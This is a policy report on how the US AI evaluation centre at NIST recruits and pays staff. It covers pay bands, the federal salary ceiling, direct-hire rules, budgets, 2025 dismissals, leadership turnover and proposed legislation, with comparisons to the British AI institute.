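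Class approvals do not need a prime minister's backing either. The Commission, which is independent of the government, issued ten of them in 2024–25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years each to learn about nuclear submarines. Another covered digital specialists on secondment to the Cabinet Office, and a third covered lawyers at the competition regulator, who were unlikely to be a priority for Downing Street.

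But the institute got the first one, and for an unusually broad purpose. Its case rested on urgency, which is easier to show when the prime minister has announced the project. Rishi Sunak founded the institute after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. His support may have sped up the negotiation, but the arrangement did not depend on him, as the institute was still appointing people under class approvals in 2025, after a change of government.

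The institute's ties to the prime minister's office probably influenced who applied more than the class approval did. Its adverts mention "direct lines to No. 10", and Leung advised the prime minister while serving as the institute's technology chief. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Another ministry could copy the class approval and still struggle to find people willing to turn down such offers.

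## United States: pay bands and hiring authorities at NIST

The British institute needed a special allowance to pay its engineers more than other civil servants of the same grade. The US centre started with a more flexible pay system because its host, NIST, had left the standard federal scale decades earlier. That scale, the General Schedule (GS), covers most federal agencies and has 15 grades with ten steps in each. NIST sorts jobs into career paths with five broad pay bands and bases annual rises on performance. Congress set up this system as a five-year experiment in a law for fiscal 1987 and made it permanent in 1996, according to *Alternative Personnel Systems*, NIST's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

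### Pay bands and the federal ceiling

The centre's technical staff belong to the scientific and engineering path, whose bands carry the prefix ZP. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) gives the ranges for Washington, and NIST's matching chart covers San Francisco, where the centre has its other office. These are the ranges for staff who do not supervise others:

| Band | GS grades covered | Washington, 2026 | San Francisco, 2026 |
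|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-III | 11–12 | $85,447–133,142 | $93,358–145,468 |
| ZP-IV | 13–14 | $121,785–187,093 | $133,060–197,200 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–197,200 | $184,950–197,200 |

NIST's advantage is largest in Band IV. An engineer who joined another Washington agency at GS-13 could earn at most $158,322 without a promotion. NIST could pay the same person up to $187,093, because Band IV also covers GS-14 and managers can set a recruit's starting salary anywhere in the band.

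The advantage disappears at the top, where Band V corresponds to a single grade, GS-15, and both stop at $197,200. That is the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, and federal law caps General Schedule pay at that amount everywhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers staff around Dallas, shows the same figure for the top three steps of grade 15.

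The pay ceiling costs staff most in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Federal salaries consist of base pay plus a local supplement, which is 33.94% of base pay in Washington and 46.34% in San Francisco. Base pay at the top step of GS-15 is $164,301, so the full supplements would bring salaries to about $220,100 in Washington and $240,400 in San Francisco. The ceiling reduces these by about $22,900 and $43,200 a year. In San Francisco, Band IV pay also reaches the ceiling, so a specialist at the top of that band gets no raise on promotion to Band V.

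The ceiling also rises slowly. It was $195,200 in 2025 and rose 1% in 2026, the same increase the president gave General Schedule staff. He left the local supplements at their 2025 percentages, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### Ways to pay more

Federal agencies can pay more than $197,200 for a few senior posts outside the bands. Scientific and professional (ST) posts are for leading researchers, and senior-level (SL) posts are for other experts who are not executives. According to the Federal Register notice, both pay from $151,661 to $209,600 in 2026, or up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified appraisal system for such staff. Managers above Band V belong to a separate corps, the Senior Executive Service, according to an archived NIST page from 2012.

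Few AI engineers would qualify for an ST post. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific and Professional Positions (ST)* describes the expected candidate as someone with a graduate degree, a national or international reputation and, typically, widely cited fundamental papers and major honours. A celebrated professor fits this description much better than a 28-year-old who is very good at building tests of cyberattack skills. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests ST and SL posts for paying senior researchers and team leads at the centre. But management duties must take up less than a quarter of an ST job, so a team lead who spends two days a week managing people would not qualify.

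NIST cannot create these posts at will. Under section 5108 of title 5 of the US Code, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's central HR agency, decides how many posts above GS-15 each agency may have. Commerce's description of ST posts does not give a number for the department, NIST or the centre.

An ST salary can exceed the ordinary ceiling by at most $30,800. Paying ten researchers that much extra would cost $308,000 a year in salary, less than the full yearly cost of one technical employee, which IFP estimates at about $350,000. The centre has a small budget but could probably afford this. The quota and the narrow definition of the job are more serious obstacles than the cost.

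NIST can also offer one-off payments to recruit or keep someone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these payments in *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023). Managers told GAO that budget limits made retention payments hard to get approved, and that people sometimes left while the paperwork was under way. One official thought the payments mattered less for the money than for showing staff that NIST valued them. NIST did not track how often it offered or paid these incentives, so it could not tell whether they worked.

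### From advert to appointment

On 3 February 2026 NIST advertised for a Member of Technical Staff to evaluate American and foreign AI models in the centre's Frontier Assessment team. The job paid $121,785 to $197,200, the combined range of Bands IV and V in Washington, and applications closed on 23 February, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026).

NIST issued the advert under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant without assessing applicants against one another or giving military veterans preference, as it would in an ordinary federal competition. A notice in the Federal Register (2012) gave NIST its own permanent direct-hire authority for most ZP jobs in Band III and above. Information technology (IT) jobs were excluded until a later notice in the Federal Register (2019). That exclusion would have mattered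 a great deal to the centre, which hires AI researchers as IT specialists.

Other agencies have since gained similar authority. In December 2023, OPM gave the whole executive branch direct-hire authority for AI jobs from GS-9 to GS-15, which lasts until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdraws it, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. NIST's own authority has no such end date.

Even when it uses direct hire, NIST must post the job on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, so a manager who meets an excellent researcher at a conference still has to ask her to apply there. Filling in the centre's own expression-of-interest form is not enough, as NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* warned candidates for a similar job in December 2025. A British class approval, by contrast, allows an appointment without an advert.

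NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants get credit for a job only if those pages list the months, years and hours they worked, and a researcher with a long publication list has to choose what to leave out. The application also includes four optional, unscored essay questions, but applicants must certify that they did not use a consultant or an AI model to write their answers.

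**The IT qualification standard.** Direct hire also leaves OPM's minimum qualifications in place. Applicants need IT-related experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. OPM defines customers broadly enough to include colleagues and other agencies, so an AI researcher could cite work on software that another team used. But customer service is an odd requirement for someone who will test frontier models, and a strong candidate who does not know the system might not think to mention such work.

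The mismatch arises because the federal government assigns every job to one of OPM's fixed occupational series. GAO found that NIST managers sometimes had to use a series that described the work badly and could fail to attract the right people. The December 2025 job was titled "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)". One advantage of the IT series is that it requires no degree. Managers elsewhere in NIST complained to GAO that they could not make offers to students in the autumn before graduation, because other series require a completed degree. However, a doctorate alone does not qualify anyone for the centre's job, so a new PhD has to present her research as experience.

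**Experience for each band.** For Band IV, this advert required a year of work equivalent to GS-12, including technical AI research or building software, and some work in a team. For Band V, it required a year equivalent to GS-14, including designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams. NIST's parallel advert for the Agent Security team, which looks for ways to attack AI systems, accepted advanced expertise in machine learning or cybersecurity for Band V without experience of leading people. Managers can therefore write adverts that open the top band to researchers who have not led people.

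Direct hire makes the most difference at the selection stage. NIST's HR office checks eligibility and sends every qualified applicant to the selecting official, who can choose any of them. In an ordinary competition, the office may send only some of the qualified applicants, and veterans' preference applies, according to NIST's *Section 8*, a guide to the agency's hiring routes. Displaced federal employees keep their priority under direct hire if they score at least 85 in the assessment. NIST can also make several appointments from one advert and pass applications to other managers.

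A recruit must pass a drug test and a suitability check for federal employment. She may then face a one-year trial period, after which her job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". She can therefore lose the job despite performing well if an official forgets or declines to sign. The certification requirement comes from a presidential order of April 2025 and applies well beyond NIST.

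NIST can extend the fixed-term appointment to a total of four years without another competition, twice the normal limit for a British exception appointment. The direct-hire rules don't require a fixed term, since OPM also allows agencies to use the authority for permanent jobs. NIST can keep staff in some research posts for up to six years, but it did not offer that here, perhaps because it classified the job as IT work.

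Budget may explain the fixed-term appointments better than hiring law does. Managers told GAO that NIST could afford only a limited number of permanent posts, although most candidates wanted one. An agency unsure of next year's budget will hesitate to hire permanently. At the end of a term, NIST could use direct hire again to make the person permanent, but it would first have to advertise the job publicly.

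### Staff on other employers' payrolls

NIST has long relied on people it does not employ. According to GAO, it had about 3,400 staff and 3,800 associates, who include guest researchers and contractors, in 2022. The centre can also bring in non-employees by several routes, some of which avoid the federal pay ceiling.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain other organisations, but not from AI companies. A professor on loan can keep a university salary above $197,200, and the university and the agency agree whether the agency repays all, some or none of it. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The arrangement suits academics who have a job to return to.

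Other federal agencies can also lend staff. If the loan is unreimbursed, the home agency keeps paying the salary. Agencies must spend their money on the purposes Congress gave them, so an unreimbursed loan is easiest to justify when the work also benefits the lender. The Energy Department, for example, might lend a specialist in weapons-related risks. IFP considers both kinds of loan useful stopgaps but says they would not be enough even for a much reduced version of the centre. Borrowed staff also take their knowledge with them when they leave.

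Guest researchers usually stay on their home institution's payroll. Non-profit partners work under research agreements, such as the one NIST announced between the centre and OpenMined. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff time, equipment and facilities to its partner but not money, so the non-profit has to pay its own staff. These partnerships add skills without adding salaries to the centre's budget, but the centre has less control over what the partners work on and when.

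NIST can hire experts and consultants by the day, but the rates are low. The maximum in 2026 is $629.84 a day, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). Over 260 working days, that is about $163,800, which is below the bottom of Band V in Washington because the calculation leaves out the local supplement. NIST suggests starting at $484.48 for someone at GS-15 level and asks managers to justify anything higher. An academic might accept this for occasional advice, but few engineers at AI companies would.

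Postdoctoral researchers are a cheaper source of junior staff. The centre's Applied Systems team takes part in a national programme that places them in federal laboratories, usually as temporary employees for up to two years. GAO found that applications to NIST under the programme fell from 207 in 2015 to about 145 in 2021, although the number of places NIST filled stayed steady. Of the 271 postdocs who worked there between 2017 and 2021, 124 moved into a term or permanent job. But few of them worked in computing, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory got less than 2% of its recruits this way.

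### Citizenship, shares and working in person

The centre employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. This requirement generally applies across the federal competitive service, and direct hire does not relax it. The US centre therefore could not employ a Briton, whereas the British institute employs an American as a team leader. As worded, the rule covers only employment, so a foreign guest researcher or non-profit partner could still contribute, though probably not to the most sensitive tests.

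A recruit must also report her finances on a confidential form within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal criminal law bars employees from working on matters that would affect their financial interests. An engineer with shares in an AI developer would generally have to sell them, get a waiver or avoid working on that developer's models. Avoiding those models might not be enough, since a damaging finding about a competitor could also raise the value of her shares.

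Selling shares is harder when the company is private, because there may be no open market for them and the company may restrict who can buy them. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists such holdings among the complications of hiring top researchers into government. The form is due after the recruit has left her old job, so a careful candidate would ask NIST's ethics officials for advice before resigning.

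NIST also expects the centre's employees to work in person. GAO describes a NIST job that attracted 52 applications when it required office attendance and 204 when NIST readvertised it with a negotiable location. About 60 of the 204 were eligible. One job is weak evidence, but the difference is large, and NIST could lift this restriction without spending any money. The centre's offices in San Francisco and Washington reduce the problem for people who already live in those cities.

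### How restrictive a host NIST is

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues in its proposal that federal hiring and funding rules slow the centre's recruitment and keep its pay uncompetitive. It reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. At the 2026 ceiling, that would be about $394,000 for new PhDs and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. FAS is arguing for a separate laboratory outside the civil service, so it has reason to stress the centre's handicaps, but the pay gap is far too wide for Band V or an ST post to close.

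The gap has little to do with NIST in particular, though. Any agency on the General Schedule would face the same ceiling, citizenship rule and conflict-of-interest law. Most would give managers less freedom than NIST does to set salaries below the ceiling. Moving the centre to an ordinary federal department could therefore make recruitment harder. A new host would help only if Congress had given it special pay powers or placed it outside the normal civil service.

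Some evidence suggests that NIST's flexibility once worked well. According to NIST's testimony, an OPM evaluation of the system for 1988 to 1995 found that NIST had become more competitive for talent and kept more of its top performers than a comparison group did. But that was long before AI companies began paying researchers very high salaries, and NIST cited the evaluation in its own favour.

GAO found that 978 of NIST's 2,278 scientific and technical staff, or 43%, had reached the top of their pay band by October 2022. The bands therefore hold down pay for many people, including some who earn well below the federal ceiling. The figure does not measure a shortage of AI staff, because most of the 978 were probably physicists, chemists and engineers with long careers. However, managers in one laboratory said companies could offer AI specialists three times what NIST paid.

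NIST also made poor use of the freedom it had. The auditors found that it used its incentives and hiring powers inconsistently and had no agency-wide process for planning its workforce. It could fix both weaknesses without a new law or a new host. Budget limits also slowed hiring. Replacing a specialist could take around six months, partly because NIST usually could not afford to hire a successor until the old employee had left.

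By 30 September 2026, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring, so even a qualified American willing to accept the salary, sell her shares and work in the office had no job there to apply for. The pay bands and direct-hire rules cannot explain this, because they affect whom the centre can attract once it has a post to fill.

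## United States: budget, dismissals and changes of leadership

All six of the centre's teams had stopped hiring by 30 September, the end of the federal fiscal year. NIST had advertised for AI researchers the previous winter, and in March 2026 the centre was still inviting AI experts to express interest, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The pay bands and hiring authorities did not change over that period, but the centre's funding probably did, because a loan that supplied about a third of its budget covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026.

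### Funding by year

Congress funds the centre through NIST's research account. In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, lawmakers set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre therefore had no guaranteed minimum. The president signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

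The $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology. IFP estimates the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million by spreading the loan over two years.

| Fiscal year | Money for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A share of NIST's $51 million for AI, plus about $5 million of the loan | Full-year stopgap law |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan | Law signed in January 2026 |
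| 2027 | $27 million | Request to Congress |

The stopgap law kept most accounts at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The timing of the loan is less certain. NIST's 2027 budget request lists a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, and none in 2026. The 2025 transfer may be the first instalment, though NIST does not link it to the centre. If the second instalment never came, the centre had closer to $10 million in 2026.

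The $27 million for 2027 is the existing $11 million plus a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, probably because it includes a routine adjustment of about $1 million in the increase. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration wanted the centre to grow but asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by 54%, mostly by ending one-off projects that Congress had added. It also asked Congress to spend less on quantum research and biotechnology.

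In mid-June, Congress was still considering the 2027 spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* contains recommendations, which are not law. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the centre had apparently not received the increase.

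With the extra $16 million, NIST planned to create 34 posts, 29 of them technical. Pay and benefits would take only $5.1 million, about a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services. NIST budgeted for 25 full-time years of work from the 34 posts in the first year, to allow for time when posts were vacant.

The planned salaries are well below what the rules permit. NIST budgeted $143,913 for each Band IV post and $169,279, the bottom of the Washington range, for each Band V post. Paying all 29 technical recruits the federal maximum of $197,200 would add about $1.3 million a year in salaries, or 8% of the increase. Budget offices may cost vacant posts cautiously and offer more later, but on these figures NIST's plan would keep many recruits' pay well below the legal maximum.

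### How many people the money buys

IFP gets its figure of about $350,000 a year per employee by multiplying the 2025 federal salary ceiling of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. At that rate, $15 million pays for about 43 people and leaves nothing for computing. If NIST could double salaries and the other costs rose in proportion, the same money would pay for about 21 people.

| Annual budget | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff at $700,000 each |
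|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 29 | 14 |
| $15 million | 43 | 21 |
| $27 million | 77 | 39 |
| $84 million | 240 | 120 |

The last column is a little too pessimistic, because the cost of an office doesn't rise with salary. If the salary doubled and the other $155,000 per person stayed fixed, $15 million would pay for about 27 people.

An exemption from federal pay law would therefore not enlarge the centre at its present budget. Even a host free to set any salary could employ only 43 people at $350,000 each.

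The centre also has to buy computing power and outside help. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for further overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With those additions, $15 million pays for about 33 people. Edaily counted 34 American evaluation staff in autumn 2026. The close match is partly luck, because both numbers are rough and Edaily's may leave out support staff, but it suggests the centre had grown about as large as its budget allowed.

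Without the loan, $10 million would pay for about 22 people on the same assumptions. A centre that had 34 staff and might face that budget would have good reason to stop hiring, even if excellent candidates would accept its salaries.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP estimated that a "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. The limited version could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The equipped version could do everything on preparing for advanced AI that the Trump administration asked of the centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

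To reach these totals, IFP sorted the centre's tasks into four groups and estimated the staff each would need. For the equipped centre, it estimated costs of $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing AI expertise into government. IFP then added one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, along with overheads, contracts and computing. It interviewed members of AI evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with the staffing of bodies such as the British institute.

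IFP's ratios imply a staff of about 57 for the limited centre and about 185 for the equipped one, so the administration's request for 2027 is close to IFP's minimum.

The estimate is rough. IFP applies one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It takes the 1.8 multiplier from NIST as a whole, which runs physics and chemistry laboratories, and then adds another 10% for overheads, so it may count some costs twice. The figure of about $6 million for computing at the equipped centre may be too low because, as IFP points out, finding out what a model can do takes repeated experiments with the software around it. People who evaluate AI models professionally may also be inclined to think that the government needs more evaluators.

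A bigger problem is that IFP estimates how many people the centre needs but assumes it can find them. It accepts that senior staff will need pay above the ordinary ceiling, but it does not estimate how many qualified Americans would work there for $195,200. If only 60 would, most of the posts would stay empty even with a budget of $84 million. Roll Call reported that Obernolte, who wanted to authorise $100 million a year, conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

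As the centre's host, NIST has some influence over its budget too, so the amount may partly reflect NIST's priorities as well as Congress's decision. IFP says NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of a research account of about $1.1 billion. Moving 1% of that account to the centre would double its appropriation, although the words "up to" in the appropriation suggest that Congress wanted a limit.

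### Dismissals and unspent money in 2025

In February 2025 NIST prepared to dismiss its probationary employees, those still in the trial period after a federal appointment. Axios' *Scoop* reported that 497 people would be dismissed, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of Chips for America, the programme that supports domestic semiconductor production. It also reported that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute, which had lost its leader earlier that month. Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for" and put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400, which means the plan covered about one employee in seven. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some staff had received verbal notices but that officials had not decided how many to dismiss.

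NIST dismissed 73 people on 3 March, about 15% of the planned number. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the chips offices and none of the 73 were technical staff. Neither Axios nor Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) says where the other 31 worked. Some may have had policy or operations jobs at the institute, but by Axios' account it kept its testers.

A court ruling may have helped to shrink the plan. A federal judge in California had just found that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, and OPM had revised its guidance. NIST still went ahead with the 73 dismissals.

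Between the two dates, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) warned that the planned cuts would damage federal AI capacity and referred to the loss of about 500 AI experts. That claim needs correcting, because most of those on the list were probably not AI experts, and most kept their jobs in March. Frazier's other concern, that insecurity would put off future applicants, holds up better, since engineers who read in February that the institute was about to disappear may not have noticed in March that it had survived.

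A new institute is especially exposed to cuts that target probationary staff. The US institute was only 15 months old in February 2025, so almost everyone it had recruited from outside NIST was still fairly new to federal employment. It could have lost most of its specialists, while an older laboratory in the same agency might have lost a few junior people. The institute would have been just as exposed in another civilian department, since the administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government.

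In late February the White House also told agencies to plan for hiring no more than one person for every four who left, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. This limit lowers *H*, the number of posts in the earlier formula.

NIST's spending in 2025 fits this explanation. Congress gave it $51 million for AI, and it committed $38.2 million, leaving a quarter unused. It left only about 3% of its quantum money and 2% of its biotechnology money unused. The unspent AI money points to a hiring limit or unattractive pay rather than a small budget. But the hiring restrictions also applied to quantum and biotechnology, so they cannot explain the whole difference. Delayed contracts or uncertainty over the institute's future may explain the rest.

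NIST's budget documents do not list the centre's staff separately, so these figures cover all of its AI work. NIST used the equivalent of 67 full-time staff on AI in 2025 and planned for 82 in 2026. It also cut posts in its research account from 2,675 to 2,450 between the two years but raised AI posts from 81 to 93. There is therefore little sign that the dismissals led to a lasting fall in AI staff, although the 2026 numbers are plans. NIST expected to spend $70 million on AI in 2026, $14 million more than Congress had appropriated. The extra $14 million would have used up roughly what was left over from 2025, so money could have become the main constraint in 2026 even though it had not been one the year before.

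### Three directors in seven months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes only one reason, that the department wanted to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the department removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

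If the Post is right, the administration turned away a specialist with experience at two leading AI companies because one of them was out of favour. No pay band or hiring rule required this. It could still make hiring harder, because Anthropic employs many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and some will now doubt that the centre wants them. But this is a single case, and a director is a more political appointment than an engineer.

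His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked for three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a public reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department's April announcement praised Fall's scientific leadership and called him the next director.

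Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the centre still did not have one in November.

By then the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Fall replaced Burns, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a November report carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

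A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By this account, the government's choice of host mattered because Commerce was too far from the people making decisions about AI. The change may give the centre more influence, but the transfer would remove three experienced people from a staff of a few dozen, even if they kept working on the same subjects.

The centre had also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The change could reduce public trust and also lead staff who came from research to leave, since publishing is part of the job's appeal for them.

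### Separating the causes

Most of the documented losses had political causes. The new administration dismissed the probationary staff, removed Burns and decided to move the three officials. A larger budget would not have prevented any of this. Employment rules made the dismissals easier, because new federal employees have little protection, but did not require them.

Money is the better explanation for the hiring stop in September 2026, though the search for a director and the planned move to the White House could also have delayed recruitment.

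None of the reports of departures mentions pay. But reporters cover directors and mass dismissals, and an engineer who leaves for a company offering three times the salary is unlikely to make the news. ABC News says the centre has "experienced departures", without giving numbers or reasons. Some of those people may well have left for better pay. NIST could help show whether they did by publishing how many technical staff left the centre each year, where they went and whether their terms had expired.

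## United States: proposals for new hiring powers or a different host

People who want a stronger US centre disagree about what holds it back. Some would keep it at NIST and exempt part of its staff from federal hiring and pay rules. Others think the work needs a different host, either another department or an organisation outside the civil service. A charitable foundation and a reserve of outside experts would work alongside either approach.

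| Proposal | Who would employ the staff | Limit it eases | Limit it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical technical experts" (House bill) | NIST | Pay and hiring procedure, for up to 15 people | Money |
| "Highly Qualified AI Experts" | Federal agencies | Pay and hiring procedure, for up to 20 people | Money |
| Contractor-run AI laboratory | A university, company or non-profit | Pay, hiring speed and number of posts | Money, and a long wait before it opens |
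| NIST Foundation | Varies by programme | Money for fellowships and partnerships | The centre's core budget and federal pay |
| Reserve of experts | Their usual employers, between short federal stints | Speed in a crisis | Everyday staffing |

None of the five proposals removes the conflict of interest that arises when an AI company's staff, shareholders or money support the testing of its models.

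### Fifteen experts at the vice-president's salary

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the centre into law as part of NIST. The version printed on 16 June would let the commerce secretary hire "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" regardless of other laws on the appointment, number, classification or pay of federal employees. The bill does not require a degree, a reputation or years of experience. A gifted 28-year-old engineer with no realistic chance of an ST post could therefore qualify, and on the face of it NIST could appoint her without advertising the job.

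Her basic pay could reach the vice-president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That is about $93,000 above the ordinary federal ceiling and more than the commerce secretary earns. It would narrow the gap with AI companies, though they would still pay a senior researcher far more.

The secretary could appoint at most 15 people this way, fewer than half of the 34 American evaluators Edaily counted. The limit is also carelessly worded. It covers everyone appointed "under this subsection", which includes the general power to appoint the centre's staff, so read literally it would limit the whole centre to 15 people. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that, but a cautious lawyer at NIST might want the wording fixed.

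The bill does not limit how long an expert may stay, but the section would expire five years after becoming law. It does not specify what would then happen to the experts' pay.

The power would be affordable. If non-salary costs stay at the $155,000 per person implied by IFP's estimate, 15 experts on the maximum salary would cost about $6.7 million a year, a third of the $20 million the bill would authorise. The rest would pay for about 38 ordinary employees if none of it were spent on computing.

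A more serious worry is that a political appointee would choose the 15 best-paid people at the centre, without the open competition that normally protects federal hiring from favouritism. Politics has already affected appointments there. The White House stepped in to remove Collin Burns four days into his time as the centre's head, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A short public record of each appointment, like the one Britain's Civil Service Commission keeps for its more senior exceptions, would be an easy safeguard.

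NIST already has a similar power, the authority to hire critical technical experts, which a Senate bill would extend through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text on GovInfo includes a section whose title calls the change an "expansion". Yet NIST's adverts for the centre's technical staff in early 2026 offered no more than the ordinary ceiling of $197,200. NIST may have used the power elsewhere or without advertising, but the legal right to pay more does not guarantee higher offers.

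### More duties, but no more money

Members introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the committee advanced it 29–0 a week later, according to *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP's FYI, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew his amendments that would have raised the authorisation to $100 million a year and lifted the cap on experts. The House Science Committee says lifting the cap would let the centre hire enough technical experts "to complete its obligations and mission".

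The committee added to the centre's obligations by voice vote, accepting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and tracking AI systems that do AI research. It postponed the question of how to staff the centre for this work.

The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, told colleagues that he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. The danger, according to Transformer, came from a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Transformer's sources said the rule kept the funding amendments from being formally introduced, but the committee's record lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn.

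An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even the full $20 million would be less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027, and less than IFP's estimate for a limited centre.

As of August 2026, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action listed no action on the bill after the committee vote. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

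The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget and on any staff shortage that affects its work. This modest provision could be useful whatever happens to the hiring power, because comparing the two would help to show whether money or hiring rules were the problem.

### The Pentagon's power as a model

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a broader version. The paper was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the usual hiring rules and pay them more than the normal range for comparable jobs. The proposal is modeled on the Defense Department's power to hire "highly qualified experts", which dates from a 2003 law.

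The House bill reserves its 15 places for the centre. Under Mahmood's plan, the centre might have to share 20 places with the rest of the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, the patent office and the weather service. The plan would do more for agencies that have no AI specialists.

The Pentagon has had its special hiring power for more than two decades, so it should be able to show how many technical specialists it has hired under it, what it paid them and how long they stayed. Congress should ask for those numbers before copying the model, because agencies often don't use the flexibility they already have.

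According to Mahmood, agencies can, for example, pay annual bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays below a separate limit, which was $250,600 in 2025. An employee at that year's salary ceiling of $195,200 could therefore have received $244,000 without OPM's approval. That $48,800 increase is about half the rise that the House bill would allow, and bonuses aren't restricted to 15 people. NIST's managers told GAO that tight budgets made it hard to get retention payments approved, so a new pay power could run into the same problem.

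Mahmood also gives some evidence that technologists will apply for government jobs without a special pay power. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. This is encouraging, but expressing interest takes little effort, and the figure does not show how many of these people could test a frontier model. Mahmood suggests that Congress give the programme $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

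### Moving to another part of government

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer's sources. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault with American companies' products. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers, while State and War have more expertise in diplomacy and military uses of AI.

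These arguments about the centre's mission are reasonable, but moving it to an ordinary department would do little for recruitment, because the department would have the same pay ceiling as NIST and probably less freedom to set pay below it.

The House bill would go no further than allowing the commerce secretary to study two options, both within the department: moving the centre to another agency or making it an agency of its own. The study would be optional.

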